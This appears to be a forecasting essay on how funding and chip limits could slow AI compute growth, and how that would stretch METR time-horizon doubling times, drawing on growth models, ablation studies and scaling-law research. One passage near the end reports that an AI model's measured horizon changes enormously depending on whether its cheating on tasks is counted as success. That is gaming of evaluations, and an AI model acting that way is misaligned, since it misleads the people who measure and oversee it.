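Edelman and Ho consider several ways they could be wrong. Better tests might let investors judge what a model is worth before customers use it. Builders might also work faster, as xAI did when it completed its first Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years. Edelman and Ho still expect a slowdown, but are uncertain how large it will be.

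Since then, investors have been much bolder than we would expect from this argument. The four largest hyperscalers spent 84 percent more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and Alphabet's commitments grew nearly eightfold in a year. Companies have signed leases of up to 30 years without waiting for the results of the previous step. The argument fits chip equipment makers better, since ASML's suppliers are still cautious about expanding.

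### Nesov's forecast of a funding limit after 2029

*Slowdown After 2028*, which Vladimir Nesov published in 2025, makes a more specific prediction about individual training systems. The computing power of the largest systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year, partly because chips were improving but mostly because developers were spending more. Nesov compared a system of 100,000 H100s from 2024, which cost $4 billion to $5 billion, with OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which would cost $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026. The cost was therefore rising about 2.35-fold a year:

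$25 billion × 2.35² ≈ $140 billion in 2028

$25 billion × 2.35⁴ ≈ $770 billion in 2030

Nesov considered $140 billion just about possible, but $770 billion possible only if AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. If spending stopped rising, computing power would grow only as fast as hardware got cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold growth he expected between 2022 and 2028 would then take another 22 years.

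Another user, commenting on *Slowdown After 2028*, started from chip production instead of budgets. If manufacturers make 30 percent more chips each year and each chip becomes 20 percent better, computing power grows 1.56-fold a year. The user suggested that chipmakers would have to accept lower profits once spending stopped rising, which would make compute cheaper. Nesov replied that profits made up at most 60 percent of a system's cost, so removing them would save less than three of the 22 years and could happen only once.

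| Yearly growth | Growth over ten years | Time needed for 2,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 29× | 23 years |
| 1.56× | 85× | 17 years |
| 3.55× | over 300,000× | 6 years |

After a decade, the two slow forecasts differ by a factor of three, but both are thousands of times below the earlier trend. Whether spending keeps rising therefore matters far more than which of the two users was right about the slow rate. If spending grew by 20 to 30 percent a year, as revenue does at large technology companies, and hardware became 1.4 times cheaper each year, computing power would grow about 1.7- to 1.8-fold annually.

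Budgets have risen faster than Nesov's caution about 2028 suggested. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, and Alphabet and Microsoft will each spend more than $140 billion, though all three will split the money among many sites. At a 10 percent return over five years, a $140 billion system would cost about $40 billion a year, including running costs. Anthropic's total compute spending had nearly reached that rate in the third quarter of 2026.

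The $770 billion system would be harder to finance. It would cost as much as the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026, or about $220 billion a year when annualized by the same method. A developer that spent 60 percent of its revenue on compute, and half of that on this one system, would need about $740 billion of revenue. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by about 80 percent a year for four years to reach that by late 2030. Its revenue has recently grown much faster, but growth usually slows as a company gets larger. Anthropic would just reach the required revenue if its revenue tripled in the first year, doubled in the second, and then rose by 50 percent and 25 percent.

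Nesov's date is still possible, but his condition that AI must succeed commercially for growth to continue is weaker evidence for a slowdown than it was in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned $27 billion in one quarter of 2026, so AI may well achieve that success.

### The telecom bust after 2000

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre. Many believed internet traffic was doubling every few months, but it was doubling about once a year. The companies built networks years before the customers for them arrived, a mistake Amodei wants to avoid.

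American telecom companies cut their capital spending by roughly half between 2000 and 2003 as lenders and shareholders lost confidence. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fibre network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. The equipment maker Nortel cut about two thirds of its workforce.

Use of the internet kept growing. Much of the new fibre was still unused, so the surviving companies could buy capacity cheaply, and households moved to broadband in large numbers. Progress in the equipment was slower. Commercial systems carried 10 gigabits per second on a single wavelength of light in the late 1990s, but carriers did not start installing 100-gigabit systems until about 2010. The bust was probably only one reason for the delay, because 100-gigabit transmission was also difficult to engineer.

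A similar bust in AI would probably make existing compute cheaper for developers that still had money, while slowing the arrival of better chips. The benefit would be shorter-lived because chips do not stay useful for decades, as fibre can. About 65 percent of Alphabet's technical investment in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for about six years, and the other 35 percent went to data centres, some parts of which can last 40 years. After a bust, developers might have plenty of buildings and power for a long time but would soon need new chips.

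The companies that pay for AI are also financially stronger than the fibre builders were. The Federal Reserve thinks AI investment may soon grow faster than investment did in the telecom boom, but notes that hyperscalers' strong cash flow reduced their need to borrow, at least until 2026. Most hyperscalers could probably survive a bust, though a developer with large commitments and little profit might not. The telecom bust is only one case, so we cannot infer from it how likely an AI bust is.

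### The likely order of the limits

Hyperscalers' spending has already exceeded their cash flow, making this the first funding limit to be reached. It will not by itself slow the growth of computing power as long as lenders and shareholders make up the difference. The limit most likely to have an effect first is investors' willingness to cover losses, because investors can change their minds within weeks and OpenAI needs their support every quarter. Companies should be able to keep borrowing for longer, and existing commitments will delay the effect of any loss of confidence. The dates below are rough judgements.

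| Order | Limit | When it could slow the growth of compute | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Investors' willingness to cover losses | At any time, and first at OpenAI | A failed or much smaller funding round, or cuts to hyperscalers' budgets for 2027 |
| 2 | Hyperscalers' operating cash flow | As soon as outside money stops filling the gap | Growth in capital expenditure falls towards 23 percent a year |
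| 3 | Fear of ordering too much | 2027–2028, if revenue disappoints | Developers sign smaller contracts although capacity is available |
| 4 | Borrowing | 2027–2029 | Lower credit ratings and bonds that companies cannot sell |
| 5 | Existing purchase commitments | From 2028, as more leases begin | Companies renegotiate leases or rent out capacity they cannot use |
| 6 | Longer lead times and the cost of a single system | 2029–2031 | The cost of the largest training systems stops rising |

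Chip rental prices would help distinguish any of these funding limits from a chip shortage, because they rise in a shortage, as they did in 2026, and fall when money is the limit.

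## Growth models that link compute to progress

Chip shortages and funding limits would both slow compute growth, but estimating how much AI progress would slow as a result requires a model that links the two. The simplest published answer is that progress would slow by the same proportion as compute growth. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker derived this result in November 2025 in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, if compute grew by 40 percent a year, the time horizon would double about every 25 months instead of every seven.

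The answer depends mainly on the assumption that better algorithms come only from more compute for experiments. If algorithms kept improving at their old pace even as compute growth slowed, the doubling time would be about 10 months.

### From compute to time horizon

The model uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *Y* | Time horizon at a 50 percent success rate |
| *C* | Training compute |
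| *E* | Compute for experiments |
| *A* | Quality of the algorithms, as the factor by which they multiply the value of training compute |
| γ | Percentage increase in *Y* when *A* × *C* rises by 1 percent |
| λ | How strongly extra compute for experiments speeds up algorithmic progress |
| β | How quickly further improvements get harder to find |
| *g*(…) | Yearly growth rate of the quantity in brackets |

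Growth rates here are natural logarithms of the yearly growth factor, which makes them easy to add. Something that grows 3.3-fold a year has a growth rate of ln 3.3 = 1.19. Halving that rate to about 0.6 leaves it growing 1.8-fold a year.

The model starts from the assumption that the time horizon depends only on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms:

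*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

*F* can be any smooth function. When two quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add up, so the horizon grows at the rate

*g*(*Y*) = γ × [*g*(*C*) + *g*(*A*)]

Next, the model needs a rule for how algorithms improve. Whitfill and colleagues take one that the economist Charles Jones used in 1995 to describe how research produces ideas. Divided by *A*, and with a constant *k*, it becomes

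*g*(*A*) = *k* × *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β

More experiments speed up progress, and earlier progress slows it down because the easy improvements are gone. Algorithms can improve at a steady rate only if the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast. That requires λ × *g*(*E*) = β × *g*(*A*), or

*g*(*A*) = (λ ÷ β) × *g*(*E*)

Finally, suppose that training and experiments each take a constant share of the developer's research compute, so that both grow at the same rate *g*. Then

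*g*(*Y*) = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × *g*

If γ, λ and β stay constant, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of research compute. λ and β are constants in the model, and Whitfill and colleagues use historical data to justify treating γ as constant too. OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates from 2018 to 2025, which is possible in this model only if γ was constant. The two grew almost equally fast, about 3.3-fold a year, so the horizon doubled each time compute doubled.

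The compute figures are rough. Whitfill and colleagues took OpenAI's spending from its tax filings and from Epoch AI, but had to guess which chips the money paid for, what they cost, and how fully OpenAI used them.

### The test on Llama and Qwen models

Whitfill and colleagues used two families of models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to check whether γ is constant. The models in each family share nearly the same algorithms but differ in training compute. If γ is constant, a graph of the logarithm of the time horizon against the logarithm of training compute should be a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

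For Llama, the researchers ran METR's tasks directly, though less carefully than METR usually does. For Qwen, they inferred time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. The 30 data points covered about a 10,000-fold range of training compute. The researchers fitted a single slope to all of them but let each combination of model family and benchmark start from its own level. After accounting for those different levels, compute explained 90.6 percent of the variation in time horizons (a shared-slope R² of 0.906).

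The line flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest model with little data for its size. The researchers therefore calculated how much compute each model would have needed to predict text as well as it did, had it used the best balance of size and data. This adjustment raised R² to 0.949. The slope was 0.454, so doubling training compute lengthened the horizon by 37 percent and a tenfold increase lengthened it 2.8-fold.

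Whitfill and colleagues do not consider this decisive, because it covers only two families and the line still bends a little. A high R² is also weak evidence for a straight line, since most smoothly rising curves look nearly straight on such a graph. More importantly, the test holds algorithms fixed, so it cannot show whether experimental compute is what improves them.

The slope also implies that algorithms have improved about 3.5-fold a year, which would account for the growth in horizons that the growth in training compute does not explain. This estimate agrees with earlier ones, but its 95 percent interval runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

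### Doubling times when compute grows slowly

Proportional growth makes the new doubling time easy to calculate:

new doubling time = old doubling time × ln(old compute growth) ÷ ln(new compute growth)

For compute that grows by 40 percent a year, this gives

7 months × 1.19 ÷ 0.336 ≈ 25 months

Time horizons have doubled every seven months on average over the long run, but faster recently. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR has since corrected a mistake in its analysis and now puts the figure since 2023 at 129 days (4.2 months), with a 95 percent interval of 104 to 158 days.

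A faster trend in horizons has to be compared with compute growth in the same years. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, so the last column of the table is probably the better match for the recent trend.

| Yearly growth in research compute | Past: 7 months, compute 3.3× | Past: 129 days, compute 3.3× | Past: 129 days, compute 4× |
|---|---|---|---|
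| 1.3× | 32 months | 19 months | 22 months |
| 1.4× | 25 months | 15 months | 17 months |
| 1.5× | 21 months | 12 months | 14 months |
| 1.8× | 14 months | 9 months | 10 months |

The row for 1.8-fold growth roughly matches 40 percent annual growth in gigawatts rather than computing power, so whether the slowdown is measured in gigawatts or computing power matters as much as the choice of trend. In every case in the table, horizons would take longer to double than the long-run average of seven months.

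The growth rates refer to compute for research, which grows more slowly than a developer's total if customers take a rising share.

### How long OpenAI's plans would delay milestones

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, which The Information had reported in September 2025. They assumed that computing power per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute stays close to its earlier trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. The forecasts end in 2030, so they assumed that compute would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate after that.

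AI would then reach 50 percent reliability in 2033 on tasks that take a person one month. If the earlier trend had continued, it would have done so in 2029. It would reach 50 percent reliability on one-week tasks two years later than on that trend, and 80 percent reliability on one-month tasks seven years later.

The slowdown delays distant milestones more because more of the required doublings happen after it begins. If the doubling time rises from 7 to 25 months, each of those doublings takes 18 months longer, so a milestone four doublings away arrives six years late. Delays are longer at 80 percent reliability for the same reason. Metavert notes that the 80 percent horizons of recent models are roughly a quarter to a tenth as long as their 50 percent horizons, which puts them two to three doublings behind.

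New measurements have already moved some of these dates. A month of work is about 167 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a horizon of 5.7 hours in March 2026, and if that doubles every seven months, OpenAI would still reach 167 hours in early 2029. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of 17.4 hours in April. From there, Anthropic would reach 167 hours in early 2028 if the horizon doubles every seven months, or in mid-2027 if it doubles every 129 days. AI may therefore pass the one-month mark before compute growth slows.

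A later slowdown would instead delay AI's ability to do longer tasks. Going from one-month to one-year tasks requires about 3.6 doublings in task length, which would take about two years at the old rate and more than seven if each doubling takes 25 months.

### Why the slowdown would arrive gradually

The proportional rule describes the long-run growth rate. When compute growth first slows, algorithms still improve quickly, because the developer has as much compute for experiments as before and new improvements are not yet harder to find. The pace falls only as further progress makes improvements harder to find and compute grows too slowly to compensate.

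The equation for *g*(*A*) shows how long this takes. The growth rate of *g*(*A*) itself is

λ × *g*(*E*) − β × *g*(*A*)

which is zero once algorithms have settled at their long-run pace. If *g*(*A*) is above that pace, the expression is negative and progress slows. Near the long-run pace, the gap closes at a rate of λ × *g*(*E*), so half of it disappears in

half-life = ln 2 ÷ [λ × *g*(*E*)]

For λ = 1, the half-life equals the doubling time of compute, which is seven months when compute grows 3.3-fold a year and about two years when it grows 40 percent a year. If λ is only 0.5, because running twice as many experiments at once produces fewer than twice as many discoveries, both half-lives double, to 14 months and about four years.

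Whitfill and colleagues leave this adjustment out of their forecasts because the half-life is only "on the order of months", though they expect it to be slightly longer in a slowdown. Leaving it out works while compute grows several-fold a year, but at 40 percent growth, ignoring a two-year delay makes the early slowdown look too abrupt.

The next table shows a sudden fall in compute growth from 3.3-fold to 1.4-fold. It assumes λ = 1 and λ ÷ β = 0.95, an estimate for OpenAI by Whitfill and Anson Ho of Epoch AI.

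| Years after compute slows | Yearly improvement in algorithms | Doubling time of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 3.11× | 7 months |
| 0 | 3.11× | 11 months |
| 1 | 1.93× | 16 months |
| 2 | 1.66× | 19 months |
| 3 | 1.54× | 21 months |
| 5 | 1.45× | 23 months |
| Long run | 1.38× | 25 months |

The doubling time jumps to 11 months as soon as growth in training compute slows, but the rest of the slowdown takes years because algorithms adjust gradually. After five years, the horizon would be about nine times its starting length, compared with five times if algorithms had adjusted immediately and 380 times on the old trend.

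In practice, the first effect would probably be less abrupt too, because developers need months to turn new compute into a finished model, and the installed stock of chips keeps growing quickly for a few years after deliveries slow.

### What researchers and reallocation could change

The basic model leaves out human researchers, whose number at OpenAI has grown about 1.6-fold a year. An appendix adds them, with researchers accounting for about two thirds of the effect of research inputs on algorithms and compute for experiments accounting for the rest. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. If compute growth starts at 3.3-fold, the same formula gives a cut of 42 percent.

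The paper's conclusion that adding staff changes little holds when compute growth halves, but not in the deeper slowdown considered here. If compute grew by 40 percent a year and research staff kept growing by 60 percent, the doubling time would be about 18 months instead of 25.

| Yearly growth in research compute | Doubling time without researchers in the model | Doubling time if staff keeps growing 60% a year |
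|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 32 months | 20 months |
| 1.4× | 25 months | 18 months |
| 1.5× | 21 months | 16 months |
| 1.8× | 14 months | 12 months |

A developer limited by revenue might also have to hire more slowly, because it pays for researchers and chips from the same revenue. Staff growth would have to fall from 60 to about 14 percent a year for the doubling time to return to 25 months. Progress might slow less if chip supply were the limit instead of revenue, because a chip shortage would not directly prevent hiring.

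The version with researchers fits the past less well. With the measured slope of 0.454, it implies that horizons should have doubled about every 10 months, while the version without researchers implies every eight. They actually doubled about every seven months, so at least one of the estimates is probably inaccurate.

A developer could also change how it divides its research compute. The basic model assumes that training and experiments grow equally fast, but elsewhere Whitfill and colleagues assume that training uses only a tenth of the total. Suppose a developer has 10 units of compute for training and 90 for experiments, and its total grows by 40 percent to 140. If it doubles training to 20 units, it still has 120 for experiments, a third more than before. If these growth rates continued for long enough, the doubling time would be about 17 months instead of 25.

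The developer could repeat this for about four years, until training took roughly 40 percent of its compute. In the fifth year, doubling training compute again would leave the developer less for experiments than it had the year before.

There is reason to doubt that developers could avoid the slowdown this way. According to the model, they would already progress fastest by splitting their research compute almost evenly between training and experiments. If they use nine tenths of it for experiments, either they are allocating it badly or the model overstates the value of large training runs. The modest size of most of Anthropic's 2026 training runs makes the second explanation more plausible.

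### Diminishing and increasing returns

The slight bend in the Llama and Qwen data could mean that each further increase in compute lengthens the horizon less than the one before. Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve that allows for this, and R² rose to 0.972. The curve includes a straight line as a special case, so R² would be expected to rise or stay the same. With the curve, the projected delay in reaching one-week tasks at 50 percent reliability is seven years instead of two.

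The difference is so large because later milestones require more and more compute when compute has become scarce. The researchers therefore treat their main forecast as the minimum delay if returns diminish and the maximum delay if returns increase.

Increasing returns are also possible. Some forecasters argue that a model that can stay focused on a task for a month needs few new skills to do so for a year. In that case, each doubling of the horizon would be easier than the last, and horizons could keep growing quickly even if compute grew slowly. METR has too few very long tasks to determine whether this is true.

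Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty, which is evidence against any constant slope. METR's new estimates put GPT-4's horizon at under 4 minutes in 2023 and Claude Sonnet 3.7's at an hour in early 2025, so leading models crossed this range during the years in which the trend accelerated. Fithian's curve becomes straight above 30 minutes, so an estimate of γ that includes earlier models may be too high for the tasks that matter now.

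### Two trends that rose together

OpenAI's staff and revenue grew along with its compute, so its history alone is not enough to determine which of them made its AI models improve. The conclusion that slower compute growth *causes* slower progress comes from the growth model's equations.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that growth in compute produced a certain share of past progress and that everything else would continue unchanged without it. If compute growth fell from 3.3-fold to 1.4-fold, the doubling time would become:

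| Share of past progress due to compute growth | New doubling time |
|---|---|
| 100% | 25 months |
| 75% | 15 months |
| 50% | 11 months |
| 25% | 8.5 months |
| 0% | 7 months |

Every row fits the data from 2018 to 2025 equally well, but the Llama and Qwen test helps narrow the range. If its slope of 0.454 also applies to leading models, growth in training compute directly produced about 46 percent of past progress, which makes the new doubling time at least 10 months. Where the doubling time falls between 10 and 25 months then depends on whether better algorithms also required more compute. Experiments on individual algorithms can test this more directly.

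A formula that Tadepalli takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives compute a smaller role in research. It makes progress in software proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. With the same labour, doubling research compute would speed up progress by 37 percent, and halving it would slow progress by 27 percent. Unlike the model of Whitfill and colleagues, this formula has no term for ideas getting harder to find. Taken literally, it implies that progress would speed up every year even if compute grew by only 40 percent a year, though it would speed up by less than before. Whether progress slows in absolute terms therefore depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find, and nobody has measured that precisely for AI.

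### The acceleration since 2023

A change in either trend can test the proportional model, and horizon growth has sped up. For compute alone to explain the fall in doubling time from 196 to 129 days, research compute would have had to grow about sixfold a year instead of 3.3-fold. The 89-day doubling time since 2024 would require about 14-fold growth a year. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's compute has grown nearly that fast, so faster compute growth may explain part of the acceleration since 2023 but not the 89-day doubling time.

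Some of the acceleration may come from changes in measurement. When METR replaced its set of 170 tasks with a larger set of 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, partly because the estimates for GPT-4 went down and those for GPT-5 went up. METR also timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler warns of a bias that nobody outside METR can test for. If more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the doubling time could change.

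Reinforcement learning offers another explanation. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this method takes up a sizable fraction of spending on compute. Developers began with very little reinforcement learning, so they could increase it much faster than their total compute, but only until it made up a large part of that total. If this one-time gain ended just as compute growth slowed, horizon growth would slow by more than the proportional model predicts, and observers might attribute the whole slowdown to compute.

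Anthropic's recent progress is also hard to reconcile with the model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a METR team studied the company for 11 weeks and estimated that its models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks.

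This counts against a model in which training compute alone drives progress, but less clearly against one that also includes experiments. Tadepalli replies that growth in Anthropic's total research compute explains much of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot easily check either view because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

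Testing the model against future data will be harder still. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and leading AI models have reached that length. The estimates also depend on how cheating is counted. Metavert reports that METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The difference is over four and a half doublings, or almost three years of progress at the long-run rate.

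Benchmark horizons may also be much longer than those for ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated to METR's scale with data OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. With a constant gap, AI would reach a given horizon in real work about three years after reaching it on the benchmark if horizons doubled at the old rate, or about ten years after if they doubled every 25 months. Naam finds that the gap has been growing, which would make the wait longer.

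## Experiments on algorithms and data when compute is scarce

Slow compute growth could stretch the doubling time of time horizons to 10 months or to 25, depending on how much algorithmic progress relies on growing compute. Controlled experiments can narrow this range. Researchers train models with and without an improvement and measure how much compute it saves at different model sizes. The results so far suggest that much past algorithmic progress depended on growing compute, although the test models were far smaller than those developers sell.

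### Why the size of a training run matters

Researchers express the value of a better method as a compute multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means the new method needs a third as much compute as the old one to reach the same result. A *scale-independent* method has the same multiplier in small and large training runs. A *scale-dependent* method has a multiplier that grows with compute, and it may even make small runs worse.

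Suppose a scale-dependent method has a multiplier of 2 today, and the multiplier doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If training runs grow fivefold a year, the multiplier reaches 8.6 after three years. If they grow by 40 percent a year, it reaches only 2.7. Someone comparing the new models with old ones would count the whole increase as algorithmic progress, although nobody had invented anything in those three years.

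### What the ablation studies found

An ablation study removes or replaces one part of a system at a time to find out how much it contributes. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested five improvements on small versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. The models had about 50 million or 110 million parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). Three of the improvements change attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it.

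| Method | What it does | Multiplier, 50 million parameters | Multiplier, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Keeps values inside the network in a steady range | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Encode the order of tokens | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention with fewer slow memory transfers | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | | 3.48 | 1.80 |
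| Multi-query attention | Reduces the memory that attention needs | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Relates each token to only some earlier ones | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues had classed the first three methods as scale-independent and the other two as scale-dependent. The results fit this only loosely. Multi-query and sparse attention improved with size, but the combined gain from the supposedly scale-independent methods fell by almost half. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and each run lasted 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of the usual length for the full model. The figures for sparse attention also conflict. At the larger size, its final loss was lower than the baseline's, but its multiplier was below 1, which implies that it did worse.

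Counting operations can also miss savings that matter to a developer short of money. FlashAttention barely changed the number of operations, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes. A developer that rents chips by the hour would pay about a third less.

Sanderson and colleagues estimated from published results that the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has a multiplier of 20 to 50. Josephson (2025), a co-author of the study, guessed in Epoch AI's newsletter that scale-dependent methods account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain. The article, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, concluded that limits on hardware would slow algorithmic progress but not stop it.

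Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested more model sizes, but smaller ones, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They swapped activation functions, position encodings, normalisation, learning-rate schedules and optimisers, and most changes gave a multiplier below 2. The improvements also overlapped, so combining them, including the change to the Transformer, gave a multiplier of only 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate gains.

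The Transformer, by contrast, saved more compute at higher levels of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that the LSTM, an older type of language model, needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor result and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating these results to the training runs of 2023 gives a multiplier of 352.

The other scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute better between larger models and more data. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this produced a 3.7-fold gain by 2023. Multiplied by the first scale-dependent gain and a further factor of 2.6 from scale-independent methods, it brings the total to about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total.

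The total is very uncertain because it depends on a small difference between the slopes of two curves. Varying that difference by 25 percent in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860, even when the curves still match the experiments at 10¹⁶ operations. Gundlach and colleagues might also have found a better LSTM with more tuning, which would shrink the gap. But the scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain in all their sensitivity tests.

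### What this implies for a slowdown

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the advantage of Transformer models over LSTMs grew by about 63 percent a year, while the compute used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. Because the advantage scales as a power of compute, it would grow by only about 12 percent a year if compute grew by 40 percent a year. This part of measured algorithmic progress would slow as soon as training runs grew more slowly. In Whitfill and colleagues' growth model, by contrast, algorithmic progress takes years to slow down.

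*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, uses figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper to estimate progress with fixed compute. From 2017 to 2025, algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold as compute grew, but would have risen only 155-fold in runs fixed at 10¹⁸ operations. Its doubling time would have been about 13 months instead of 7, making progress roughly half as fast.

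The next table applies these results to time horizons. It uses the slope from the Llama and Qwen test, which implies that training compute directly accounts for about 46 percent of past horizon growth and algorithms account for the rest. In the table, compute growth falls from 3.3-fold to 1.4-fold a year. The scale-independent part of algorithmic progress continues as before, and the scale-dependent part slows in proportion to compute growth.

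| Share of algorithmic progress that does not depend on scale | Doubling time of the time horizon |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10 months |
| 50% (Forethought's estimate with fixed compute) | 15 months |
| 12% (Gundlach and colleagues) | 21 months |
| 0% | 25 months |

The 12 percent is probably too low for this purpose, because it was calculated as if the Transformer's whole gain depended on scale, when the design also helped in small runs. So 15 months is the better guess. But both estimates depend mostly on one invention from 2017, which is weak evidence of what researchers will find next.

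The scale-dependent share could also be larger. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant multiplier of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Forethought cites two studies that found multipliers of 7 and 20 at larger scales, and in both studies the multiplier rose with compute.

Forethought also suggests that the past may mislead in the other direction, because each increase in compute may make a new set of methods worth using, and the next set could be richer than the last. In a slowdown, researchers would gain new sets more slowly but have more time to search the current one.

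### Better data or better models

Neither ablation study tested data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. Researchers trained each combination with up to 10¹⁹ operations and scored it on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave a multiplier of 12.0 over the six years, and better model designs gave 3.7.

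Changing algorithms and data together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The six-year gain is well below the 44-fold figure from multiplying the two separate results, and the annual rate is below a common industry estimate of threefold. Small training runs miss methods that help only at scale, and public text datasets exclude text that developers have made or bought for themselves. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that data quality may explain most progress in software, but warns that different assumptions could change its estimates nearly tenfold.

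Data filtering may matter less for large models because they can learn from almost any text, whereas small models have little capacity to spare for poor text. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute, but using all the data worked best once compute was high enough. If this pattern holds, slower compute growth would preserve some of the value of filtering.

### How developers test ideas on small models

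Developers cannot try every idea at full size. They train several small models with the new method and several without it, fit a curve to each set and compare what the curves predict for a large model. The usual curve is

loss = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other symbols are constants that researchers fit to the results.

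Training a model takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *N* and *D* usually grow together, so small tests take far less compute than large ones. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million. A developer whose compute grows slowly can therefore still test many ideas, provided that the results carry over to larger models.

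The results of small experiments have often not carried over to larger models. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI concluded from small models that developers should spend extra compute mostly on more parameters. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow equally fast. In the meantime, developers had trained several large models on too little text. Later work traced much of the disagreement to choices that distort the results of small experiments, such as which parameters to count.

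Lourie and colleagues found that poor tuning is the most important cause of failure. They varied settings such as the learning rate, which controls how strongly each training step changes the model. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they could not fit a reliable curve, but with 256, the curve predicted larger models well. Small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. An idea can therefore look bad in a small test only because researchers used the wrong settings.

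Noise also causes errors, which grow with the difference in size between the test models and the full-size model. Lourie and colleagues repeated an estimate with different samples of runs. The curves agreed near the tested sizes but diverged at larger ones, because each had a different value of *E*. When the team compared two placements of normalisation layers, the worse one appeared better at very large sizes if each curve had its own *E*, but not if both curves shared the same value.

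The method also works only if the training data stays the same, because when the data changes, a lower loss may not mean a more capable model. Small tests are therefore least reliable for data improvements, which produced the largest gains in the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment.

### What repeated text is worth

Developers who run out of new text can train on the same text again. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) showed that repetition has diminishing returns, but that up to about four passes over a text are nearly as good as the same amount of new text. In its formula, each repeat helps a little less than the one before, but extra passes never make the model worse.

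In practice they can. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes. After enough repetition, models overfit, meaning that they memorised their training text at the expense of patterns that apply elsewhere. Lovelace and colleagues added a penalty to the usual curve, which in its simplest form is

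penalty = *P* × extra passes × *N* ÷ unique tokens

where *P* is a constant. The penalty grows with model size, so a developer with spare compute should at some point train a larger model for fewer passes. The team tested this with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A model with 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes predicted text better than one with 950 million parameters and 7 passes, which the older formula recommended.

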